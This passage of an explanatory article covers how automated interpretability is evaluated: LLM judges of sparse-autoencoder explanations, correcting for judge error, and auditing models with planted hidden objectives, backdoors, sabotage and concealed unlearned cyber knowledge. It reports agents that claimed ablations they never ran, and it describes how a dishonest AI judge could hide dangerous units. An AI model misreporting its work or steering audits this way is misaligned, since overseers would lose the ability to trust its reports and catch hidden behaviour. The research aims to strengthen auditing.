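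The answer format matters too. The medical study's judge estimated the probability that each latent would fire on each text. The tests used up to three firing and three non-firing texts per latent, yet 76% of the judge's answers were 0.1 or lower. Even so, the probabilities tended to be higher for texts on which the latent fired more strongly. A team that used 0.5 as the cut-off would therefore wrongly conclude that many explanations had failed. It could get useful verdicts from the same answers by using checked examples to set the cut-off.

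### When the explainer and judge are related

Studies commonly use the same model to produce explanations and evaluate them. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced all the explanations and evaluations. The medical study used MedGemma for both in its main test.

If the same model writes explanations and judges them, it may make the same mistakes in both roles. For example, it might describe a latent as responding to "formal tone" but count any sentence with a semicolon as formal. As the judge, it could then predict the latent's activations well, while a person who read the explanation would not. The score would measure how well the model interprets its own wording.

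A team can test for this by having two models each explain the same latents and each judge both sets of explanations. Here are some invented scores:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations by A | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Explanations by B | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The models give their own explanations an average score of 0.82 and each other's 0.78, so a match between explainer and judge adds 0.04. Model A also writes better explanations on average and judge A gives slightly higher scores, but neither fact shows favouritism. The 0.04 difference could reflect favouritism, or it could have a legitimate cause, such as the explainer and judge having learned the same technical terms. People should therefore check some of the explanations on which the judges disagree.

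Jin and colleagues use separate models to explain and judge. To test whether their results depended on the judge, they replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, and the two judges' scores correlated at between 0.81 and 0.94 for each SAE design. Both models come from the same company, so the comparison can't rule out shared errors. The medical study used a more varied set of judges, with MedGemma, another Gemma model and a Qwen model scoring the same pairs of latents and texts. Their predictions correlated at between 0.49 and 0.83 when they used written explanations, but only 0.17 to 0.56 when they used raw example texts. Clear explanations seem to leave less room for each judge's own interpretation. Even judges from different companies can make the same mistakes, though, because they are trained on much of the same web text.

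### Bad unit, bad explanation or bad judge

A low score can come from a unit with no clear meaning, an explanation that misses the meaning, or a judge that misapplies the explanation. The intruder test from Paulo and Belrose helps to tell a bad unit from a bad explanation. Puri and colleagues use four scores, each from 0 to 1:

| Score | How FADE measures it | Likely problem if it is low |
|---|---|---|
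| Clarity | A language model writes text from the explanation, and the tool checks whether the unit fires more strongly on it than on random text | The explanation is imprecise or wrong |
| Responsiveness | A judge marks natural passages that contain the concept, and the tool checks whether the unit fires more strongly on them than on others | The explanation doesn't match what the unit responds to |
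| Purity | The tool uses the same marked passages to check whether strong activations occur only with the concept | The unit has other meanings, or the explanation covers only some of them |
| Faithfulness | The tool changes the unit's activation, and a judge checks whether the model writes more about the concept | The unit doesn't promote the concept |

For clarity and responsiveness, the tool compares every passage that has the concept with every passage that lacks it. If $q$ is the share of these pairs in which the passage with the concept has the higher activation, the score is

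$$|2q-1|$$

A unit that wins 90% of the comparisons scores 0.8, and one that wins half scores 0. Because the score is an absolute value, a unit that loses every comparison also scores 1, which accounts for neurons that represent a concept with negative activations.

One latent fired on phrases like "having something under one's belt", but its explanation was "belt". Natural passages with strong activations contained the word, so responsiveness and purity were high. Clarity was low because text written about belts seldom used the idiom. This combination suggests that the unit is good but its explanation is bad. Another unit fired strongly on "each" but also on many unrelated words. This lowered both clarity and purity, so the problem was probably the unit itself.

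The "belt" problem seems to be common in SAEs. Latents had higher average responsiveness and purity than neurons but lower average clarity, partly because a group of latents had explanations that were close but too imprecise. Clarity also fell from 0.57 to 0.46 when the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 65,000 latents. Finely divided concepts are harder to explain precisely, so the problem may be especially serious for rare features.

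FADE alone can't identify a bad judge, because it relies on the same language model to write some test passages and rate the others. If that model doesn't know a technical term, a good unit with a good explanation may get low clarity and purity scores. Faithfulness has a separate weakness. It counts only increases in writing about a concept, so a neuron that suppresses the concept can score zero.

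*DECODE* adds human review to automated explanation. Three language models explain each latent, and the tool scores each explanation in three ways. It also groups similar phrases from the explanations to show where the models agree. Agreement is only limited evidence that an explanation is right, since the models can share a bias. An expert then decides whether the latent is well explained, has no coherent pattern, or has a pattern that the models missed.

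Before judging the explanations, the expert also compares similar latents. In one case, a latent fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", and a second latent fired only on "state". The expert labelled the pair a faulty split of a single concept. Each explanation matched its latent's behavior, so scoring them one at a time wouldn't have revealed the problem.

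Three interpretability researchers used the tool on an SAE with 16,384 latents. Each spent about two hours labelling examples, and a simple classifier then extended their labels to the rest. *DECODE* compares these labels with a reference set of 233 latents, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five possible diagnoses.

| Source of the diagnosis | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
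| One expert, with the classifier | 0.37–0.41 |
| Two experts, with the classifier | 0.50–0.54 |
| All three experts | 0.62 |

The automatic scores were especially poor at separating out bad units. Of the latents with no coherent pattern, 58% scored high enough to count as well explained. This may be partly because the cut-off for the average score was only 0.35, while random guessing gives 0.5 on each test.

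The three-expert result of 0.62 covers only latents that at least one expert labelled by hand and uses no classifier labels, so it isn't an estimate for all 16,384 latents. Classifiers supplied nearly all the labels for the full SAE, and their labels scored only 0.23–0.29 on the same reference set. That set contains more difficult cases than usual. It also isn't an independent standard, because one of the tool's developers settled its answers after reading reasons written by Claude Opus 4.8.

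A team can locate the fault in a particular case by changing one part at a time.

| Change | Likely fault if the result improves |
|---|---|
| A person uses the same explanation on the same passages | The judge |
| The same judge uses an explanation written by a person | The original explanation |
| Neither helps, and people find no pattern in new firing examples | The unit |

If the judge scores 55% with the explanation "legal deadlines" and a lawyer scores 90% with it, the judge is probably the problem. If both score 55% with that explanation but 90% with "deadlines for filing appeals", the original explanation was too broad. A clear pattern doesn't prove that a unit is good, though, so retraining the SAE is still a useful check.

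### How judges compare with people

Jin and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini's predictions matched people's 97.3% of the time. Three annotators each studied 30 latents and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate each one. But the correlation between the scores from people and from the model averaged only 0.74, and was 0.63 for one annotator.

Both results can be true because many passages are easy. If ten of the 15 passages are clearly unrelated to the explanation, a person and a model can agree on all ten and only 90% of the other five, and still match on about 97% overall. The annotators also wrote their own explanations before making predictions, so the comparison tests explaining and judging together and doesn't show how often the judge misapplies a given explanation.

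Larger comparisons with people can be expensive. For image networks, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that paying online raters to label 50,000 images for a single explanation costs about $600. Its method reduces the cost by a factor of about 40 while measuring the correlation between the concept and the neuron's activation across the whole dataset, instead of checking only the images that activate the neuron most.

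Choosing which images to show gives a reduction of about 13 times. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text and needs little compute, estimates where the concept is present. The method then picks more often the images that contribute most to the estimated correlation, such as those with both the concept and a strong activation. To avoid biasing the result, it weights each image by its normal chance of selection divided by its new chance, so an image ten times as likely to be picked counts one-tenth as much. The method draws a fifth of its sample uniformly, so an image for which SigLIP's estimate is wrong still has at least a fifth of its normal chance of selection.

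The other reduction, about three times, comes from combining ratings better. Raters were wrong about 23% of the time. As *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of the study, explains, even small error rates can ruin the result for a rare concept because false sightings outnumber real ones. If $k$ of $m$ raters say that a concept is present, $\eta$ is their error rate, and $\beta$ is the probability before anyone looks, the updated probability is

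$$\frac{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\beta(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}+(1-\beta)\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

With $\beta=0.05$, two "yes" answers out of three give only a 15% probability that the concept is present, although a majority vote would count it as present. Three out of three give 66%. For a concept in one image in 1,000, three out of three give less than 4%, and it takes six unanimous raters to pass 50%. The formula assumes that raters' mistakes are independent. Six calls to the same AI judge wouldn't provide as much evidence, because the judge could make the same mistake every time.

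The main study compared five explanation methods on 100 neurons in each of two image networks. Three raters looked at each of 180 images per neuron. Evaluating the 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations cost $2,160 instead of roughly $90,000. The table gives average correlations, first with SigLIP's estimate as the starting probability for each image, then with the same starting probability for all images.

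| Method | With SigLIP's estimates | With equal starting probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| MAIA | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Oikarinen and Weng's Linear Explanations ranked first. The method normally combines weighted concepts, but here it was limited to one per neuron. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use language models, did no better than the simpler CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this is because the language-model methods focus on images with the strongest activations, which makes their explanations too specific.

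However, the winning version of Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to find its concepts, so the explanation method and the evaluation may share errors. The method's lead over CLIP-Dissect shrank from 0.07 to less than 0.02 when the starting probabilities were equal, and that smaller lead wasn't statistically significant in either network. Two of the study's authors also created the winning method. The study shows more clearly that all five methods scored low, with none much above 0.2.

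Specialist concepts need expert raters, as in the medical study. Five medical experts read explanations of 30 latents and judged whether each latent would fire on a given passage. Their average ratings correctly classified 27 of the 30 passages, with three misses and no false alarms.

This result shows that experts can use good explanations, but it is weak evidence about an average latent because the researchers drew the 30 latents from the 60 with the highest automatic scores. The sample is also small, so identifying 12 of 15 firing passages is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%. The result also doesn't show how many good explanations the judge had wrongly scored low, because the sample included none of those. To learn that, experts would have to check latents from the whole range of scores.

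### Correcting for a known error rate

Once a team knows how often its judge is wrong, it can estimate how many explanations are really good. Let $g$ be the true share of good explanations, $s$ the share of good ones that the judge accepts, and $c$ the share of bad ones that it rejects. The judge accepts some explanations of each kind, so the total share it accepts is

$$a = gs+(1-g)(1-c)$$

Solving for $g$ gives

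$$g=\frac{a+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of all explanations. On a sample that people have checked, it accepts 95% of the good ones and rejects 50% of the bad ones. The true share of good explanations is then

$$g=\frac{0.80+0.50-1}{0.95+0.50-1}=\frac{0.30}{0.45}\approx 67\%$$

Out of 900 explanations, 600 would be good and 300 bad. The judge would accept 570 of the good ones and 150 of the bad ones, or 720 in all, which is the 80% we started with. About 21% of the accepted explanations would be wrong. The correction doesn't identify which ones, so a catalogue of accepted explanations would still contain all 150.

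The estimate is only as good as the checked sample. If people checked $n_g$ good explanations and $n_b$ bad ones, and the judge has processed so many others that $a$ is known almost exactly, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{s+c-1}\sqrt{\frac{g^2s(1-s)}{n_g}+\frac{(1-g)^2c(1-c)}{n_b}}$$

With 100 of each, the 67% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Reducing that to 3 points would take about 1,000 of each. The margin grows quickly as $s+c$ approaches 1, because the judge then accepts good and bad explanations at nearly the same rate and its verdicts provide almost no information.

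If people can check explanations from the batch in question, they can get a smaller margin with the same 200 checks. They could check 160 random accepted explanations and 40 random rejected ones. If 79% of the accepted ones and 17% of the rejected ones turn out to be good, the overall share is $0.80\times0.79+0.20\times0.17$, again about 67%, with a margin of only about 5.5 points. The first formula is more useful when a team has measured the judge's error rates once and wants to apply them to many later batches.

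Applying old error rates to rare features can produce badly wrong estimates. Suppose the judge accepts 85% of explanations for rare latents. The error rates above would imply that 78% are good. But if the judge accepts only 90% of good explanations for rare latents, and rejects only 20% of bad ones, the true share is

$$\frac{0.85+0.20-1}{0.90+0.20-1}=50\%$$

Rare features need their own checked sample. If a third of their explanations are bad, finding 100 bad ones takes about 300 checks. Foreign-language and technical features also need their own sample if the judge is less accurate on them.

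Human checkers also make mistakes, and three firing passages may be too few for anyone to tell whether an explanation is right. For a rare unit, the checkers should also test newly written passages and near misses. Two people should independently check at least some of the same units. The experts who used DECODE had only moderate to substantial agreement, and differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a latent well explained. Treating one person's verdicts as the truth would build that person's strictness into the correction.

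### Trusting AI to audit AI

Error rates measured on a checked sample may not apply when a model has a reason to mislead the people using it. In 2023, Olah asked whether people should trust an AI to help audit the safety of AI systems. He saw strong reasons to automate interpretability, because AI was improving so quickly that human analysis might not keep up, but he preferred a version that people could do themselves, if possible. He compared automated interpretability to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which people can't fully follow.

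Olah thought the trust problem might be solvable, but he worried that many ways around it would make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safeguards. Suppose an interpretability audit and a set of behavioural tests each miss 10% of dangerous models. If their failures are independent, both will miss 1% of dangerous models. But if the same AI model chooses the test prompts and judges the explanations, both checks could miss a model whose dangerous behaviour depends on a trigger the judge doesn't recognise. If the audit misses half of the models that the behavioural tests miss, both will miss 5% of dangerous models. Models can also write explanations that mislead the people and models that read them.

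In detection scoring, the judge's predictions are compared with measured activations, which the judge can't change. This helps protect against inflated scores, because to give a bad explanation a high score, the judge would still have to predict the activations correctly, perhaps by exploiting a shortcut in how the software built the test. Giving a good explanation a low score is much easier, because the judge only has to answer badly. A dishonest judge could therefore hide a unit among the thousands that seem to have no clear meaning.

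The facts also cover only the passages that someone chose to test. If an AI agent chooses them, it can leave out the ones that matter. An agent may also misreport its experiments. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code showed they hadn't. It also notes that researchers don't yet have the tools to evaluate agents used as evaluators. Separate software should therefore record every input and activation, and calculate the scores without relying on the agent's report.

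Some important questions have no measured answer. For example, software can check whether a latent fires on requests to hide a mistake, but whether that latent makes the model dangerous is a matter of judgement. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* is optimistic about automating interpretability, but its case depends on being able to verify progress automatically, and it says simple automation is likely to help only with safety problems that have well-specified objectives.

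Another approach is to use a weaker judge that people have more reason to trust, perhaps because it can't carry out a complicated deception. EleutherAI found that smaller, faster models can give reliable detection scores, since detection is easier than simulation. Puri and colleagues tested several models on a related task, deciding how clearly a concept appears in a passage. The table shows how often each agreed with GPT-4o.

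| Judge | Concept absent | Concept partly present | Concept clearly present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64% | 22% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77% | 10% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 15% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89% | 32% | 93% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93% | 45% | 79% |

The 8-billion-parameter model did fairly well on clear cases, but it would still make many mistakes over so many passages. GPT-4o found the concept absent from about 243,000 passages and clearly present in about 20,000. If the smaller model disagreed on 18% of the first group, that would be about 44,000 passages, more than twice the number where GPT-4o found the concept clearly present. GPT-4o can be wrong too, so these figures measure agreement rather than accuracy.

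A weak judge is most useful for simple explanations that a team can test on checked examples, and least useful for obscure technical triggers, which may matter most. A smaller judge also isn't necessarily independent of a larger model from the same company, since it may have learned from the larger model's answers and could share its blind spots.

The remaining reply is Olah's own suggestion of a middle ground, in which AI speeds up the research but people verify the important parts. This requires explanations that help people find mistakes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) judges explanations by this standard. In its example, a doctor has to decide whether to accept a model's prediction, and the explanation should give the doctor enough insight to notice if the model is wrong. An explanation that only makes the prediction sound convincing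 would fail.

People don't have time to verify every latent. The experts who used DECODE took roughly a minute per label in its later stages. At that speed, one person would need about 80 working years to check ten million latents and about 17 hours to check 1,000. If an AI judge chooses the 1,000, people may never see the latents it wrongly dismissed. They should therefore also check a random sample of the dismissed latents and run their own searches for the behaviours that worry them most.

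The order in which people see the evidence also affects their judgments. One of DECODE's three experts read the phrases the explainers agreed on before looking at the examples, and later had to reverse three decisions. The other two looked at the examples first and didn't have this problem. A checking tool should therefore show people the passages and activations first, and the AI's explanation only after they have written down what they think the unit does.

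## Testing the procedure where the answer is known

Checking a judge against people measures the errors of one step, but a rare feature can be missed at any step. If a feature has a 90% chance of passing each of four steps (the search, the explanation, the scoring and the test of its effect), and failures are independent, it has only about a 66% chance of passing all of them. Researchers can't check such a figure on an ordinary model because they have no list of what the model contains. They therefore test their tools on cases where they know the answer, usually because they planted it.

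### Functions and images with known descriptions

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 small functions that behave somewhat like parts of a network. A tool has to describe what each function does by running it on any inputs it chooses, without seeing the code. Some functions act like neurons and return a number for how closely a word relates to a concept. The one for "road transport" returned 0.98 for "car" and 0.001 for "airplane". Others have a deliberate exception, such as a function that returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America.

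To mark a description, a language model reads it and picks which of three examples it fits, so guessing scores about 0.33. The researchers compared an agent that chose its own inputs with a method that saw only ten fixed examples, and with an agent that started from those examples. These are the scores for GPT-4:

| Function | Agent alone | Fixed examples only | Agent starting from the examples |
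|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to a concept | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Factual relation, such as country to capital | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The agent alone did badly on concepts because it tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. The fixed examples always included two related words, so there was no need to search for them. Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

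Agents also missed exceptions that covered a small part of the input range. These exceptions are the closest equivalent in this test to a second feature that a neuron rarely responds to. If a numerical function departs from its usual rule on an interval ten units wide, 20 random inputs between −128 and 128 have a 45% chance of missing it. Agents sometimes described a function wrongly even when they had collected the right data. In one case, GPT-4 tried every whole number from −50 to 50, and the output dropped sharply between about 5 and 8, but GPT-4's final description put the drop between −6 and 0.

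GPT-4 is now an old model, so these scores don't show what current agents can do. In Tan and colleagues' 2026 test, the most selective agent came close to the experts, though only on concepts known to have a good latent.

For image networks, *CoSy* (2024) uses an image generator to draw whatever the explanation describes, such as polka dots. It then compares the neuron's activations on these images and on ordinary photographs. One of its scores, the AUC, is the chance that a random generated image activates the neuron more strongly than a random photograph. The AUC is about 0.5 for a useless explanation and 1 for a perfect one.

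This is a weaker kind of known answer, because the researchers know what the images show but not what the neuron does. Explanations that are too narrow can therefore score very highly. If pets appear in 5% of the photographs, the explanations "cat" and "pet" would both score about 0.975 for the earlier neuron that fires on pets, because it fires on nearly every generated image in either case.

*LINE* (2026) uses a language model to improve explanations over several rounds, and uses CoSy as a benchmark. It also generates images of candidate concepts, much as CoSy does. A high CoSy score for such a tool may partly come from using the same kind of test to develop the explanations. The same may be true of SAGE's large gains on writing text that activates a latent.

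### Models with planted behaviours

In a more realistic test, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a whole language model and ask people who don't know the behaviour to find it. In March 2025, Anthropic did this with a model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a model's answers during training. Reward models make mistakes, so an answer that scores well can be bad for the user.

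Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send it prompts, and failed. Access to a model's internals probably helped, but four teams are too few to show how much. SAEs helped because the teams could see which latents fired and read what those latents represented. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so their success can't all be credited to the SAEs.

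Anthropic then automated this kind of work. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents that uncovered hidden goals, built safety evaluations and found concerning behaviours in tests. Anthropic has used them to help audit its Claude 4 models.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent succeeds. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country and resistance to AI regulation, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which gave 56 models, and also trained the models not to confess. Some models had admitted their behaviour about half the time when asked, but only about 2% of the time after the most effective version of this training.

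The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was correct. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this to over 50%. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts, ran them all, and showed the agent the results.

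SAEs helped less on average, but they led the agent to one behavior it never discovered through conversation. Some of the models that resisted AI regulation did so only in discussions of policy. The SAE tool listed the latents that fired most strongly across 50 general prompts. They included "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks", so the agent knew what to ask about. However, these latents were easy to find because training had made them active even on unrelated prompts. A trigger whose latents stay inactive on ordinary text would not have appeared in the list.

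Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent by checking whether its output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The agent might use a good tool only five or ten times before going back to conversation, follow a false lead, or see the hidden behaviour and treat it as incidental. Someone who tested only the tools would therefore have overestimated how well the whole procedure worked.

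In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model using written descriptions of its activations. One model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Agents with these descriptions did better than the alternatives. They could succeed without the misaligned model's training data, which the successful teams in Anthropic's game had.

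All 56 AuditBench models had something to find, and wrong guesses weren't penalized, so the agent's success rate doesn't measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag either of two harmless ones. But with so few models, these results are compatible with a procedure that misses up to 63% of such saboteurs and wrongly flags up to 78% of harmless models. The saboteurs also weren't trained to conceal what they were doing.

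### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. This may leave a much clearer trace than a behaviour that develops during ordinary training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this with three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained each habit into two small language models using seven methods, and adjusted the training so that different versions of a model showed the same habit about equally often.

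The way the researchers trained a habit still strongly affected how easily they could find it. The table shows how often an activation oracle led to the right answer.

| How the model learned the habit | Average success |
|---|---|
| All seven direct training methods | 41.1% |
| Examples built into the model's original preference training | 10.8% |
| Imitating the replies of another model that had the habit | 16.3% |
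| Imitating a model that had learned it from extra preference training | 6.0% |

Preference training teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Adding the examples to the original preference training is closest to how a behaviour might develop naturally, and it made the habits much harder to find. SAEs provided little evidence in these experiments. The best results with other methods generally required the original model for comparison.

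One possible explanation is that the extra training examples are written in an unnatural style, which leaves a trace. A model that learns by imitating another model's normal replies doesn't pick up that trace. Mixing the examples with an equal amount of unrelated text didn't reliably hide the habit.

These models had only about a billion parameters, and the habits were harmless, so the percentages may not apply to dangerous behaviours in large models. AuditBench also found that the training method had a large effect. Models trained on documents describing a behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on conversations that showed it.

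Both results suggest that planted behaviours are often easier to find than natural ones, but they can also be harder to find. AuditBench's models were trained not to confess, while a model with an accidental bad habit might not have been. A natural behaviour could also be very common and easy to notice. Developers should therefore test a tool on the same behaviour planted in several ways, including those that are hardest to detect.

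### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

Researchers who have both the original model and a fine-tuned copy can look for planted behaviours in how the neurons changed between the two. Shone and Dunlap tried this on models with several kinds of planted behaviour. Some had backdoors, behaviours that appear only with a trigger. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output.

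新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the results of a blind test on 68 adapters, which are small sets of changes to a model's weights. Fifty-eight contained a hidden behaviour and ten were clean. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each set of tools.

| Tools | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Also pushing the model in the direction that fine-tuning had changed most | 61% |
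| Also readings from its neurons | 75% |

The neurons therefore added 14 percentage points to what a simpler comparison had achieved. With only 58 models, the 75% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, so the auditor and judge could make the same mistakes.

In one case especially relevant to rare features, a model had learned to talk about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings still identified it all three times. It could do this because fine-tuning had changed the neurons themselves.

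Fine-tuning seems to reuse neurons that already have a role, so a catalogue of the original model's neurons is useful for auditing later versions. If a changed neuron was known to promote words about a particular country, for example, an auditor would have a good idea of what to investigate. But the method can't find a behaviour that was already in the original model, because it wouldn't appear as a change.

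Neurons are less impressive as detectors of known concepts. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons to detect harmful text without using labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier is therefore the better choice for a team with plenty of examples, though a neuron may be the better starting point for a rare concept with only two or three known examples.

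### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Unlearning is training intended to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. It provides another test with a partly known answer, because researchers can check what the model knew before this training. Shone and Dunlap used 1,987 multiple-choice questions to study 23 models trained to unlearn dangerous cybersecurity knowledge.

Some models chose the correct letter only about 25% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing among four options. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

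According to 新智元, the methods hid knowledge in two main ways. Some made the model react to cybersecurity text as if it were a trigger, which disrupted its calculations. Others let the answer form in the middle layers, then suppressed it near the output by increasing the activations of neurons that were active on all text, typically by 3 to 50 times.

Changing the model's internals could undo some of the unlearning. Two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions mainly in one direction. Removing that direction raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In some other models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the suppressed answers.

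Evidence from outside the model also suggests that facts can be recovered after unlearning. In 2024, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on others that couldn't be worked out from the first group. Accuracy on those other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that changing the questions and using strategic prompts can expose information that standard tests suggest is gone.

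A model can rank the correct answer first without knowing it. The correct option may have more natural wording, and questions that the model answered correctly before are more likely to have such clues. A useful control would score the same questions with a model that never learned the subject. The recovered answers in K-FADE and CUT are stronger evidence, because removing a direction is unlikely to create specific knowledge.

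The remaining nine models may have lost the knowledge, or they may still have it in a form this test couldn't detect. A low test score is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a capability.

### Estimating recall with planted features

Recall is the share of existing features that a procedure finds. If researchers plant $k$ features and the procedure returns $r$ of them, the estimate is

$$\hat R = \frac{r}{k}$$

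Suppose a team invents 20 coffee shops and trains a model to know a different fact about each one. The team checks that the model has learned the facts, then adds a few mentions of the shops to the search corpus. People who don't know the shops' names run the whole procedure. Under rules the team wrote beforehand, a shop counts as found only if the final report identifies a unit for it and gives a correct explanation.

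If the procedure finds 15 of the 20, estimated recall is 75%, but true recall could be from about 51% to 91%. Even if it finds all 20, true recall could still be 86%. To be 95% confident that recall is above 95%, the team would have to plant 59 features and find every one.

These ranges assume that each planted feature is found or missed independently of the others. But twenty coffee shops described in the same style may all be easy to find for the same reason. AuditBench's 56 models contain only 14 different behaviours, so they provide less evidence than 56 models with unrelated behaviours would.

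The team should also report recall separately for different firing rates, which it can set by controlling how often each planted feature appears in the corpus. Here are some invented results:

| Firing rate | Planted | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 tokens | 25 | 24 | 96% |
| 1 in 10 million tokens | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| 1 in 1 billion tokens | 25 | 2 | 8% |

Overall recall is 55%, but this depends on the team's choice to plant equal numbers of features at each firing rate. If 90% of the model's own features are in the rarest group and 5% are in each of the others, expected recall is only 15%. Even that estimate assumes that planted and natural features with the same firing rate are equally easy to find.

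Under that assumption, the team can also estimate how many natural features it has missed. Suppose a procedure with 75% recall finds 60 natural features, and the team confirms that all 60 are real. The estimated total is $60/0.75=80$, so about 20 are missing. Using the range of 51–91% for recall, the number missing could be from about 6 to 58.

People sometimes treat the miss rate on planted features as a lower bound on the miss rate for natural ones, because planted features may be easier to find. This is valid only if the natural features are at least as hard to find at each firing rate and at least as rare overall. The search for natural features must also have no advantage over the search for planted ones, such as more computing time or better clues about where to look. Even then, five misses out of 20 don't establish a lower bound of 25%, because the true miss rate for planted features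 could be as low as 9%.

A planted coffee shop may well be easier to find than a real one, because the team might have to repeat an invented shop's name hundreds of times to teach it to the model, while the model may have learned about the real shop from a few reviews. The team can test how much repetition affects recall by planting some shops with as few repetitions as possible and comparing recall for these shops with recall for the other planted shops.

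For each planted feature that the procedure misses, the team should record which step failed. If the corpus contained examples but no unit stood out, more text may not help, and the team could try another dictionary. If the search found the right unit but the judge rejected a correct explanation, the team should fix the judge first. The trial should also include models with nothing planted in them to measure false positives, because a procedure that reports a hidden behaviour in every model would have perfect recall.
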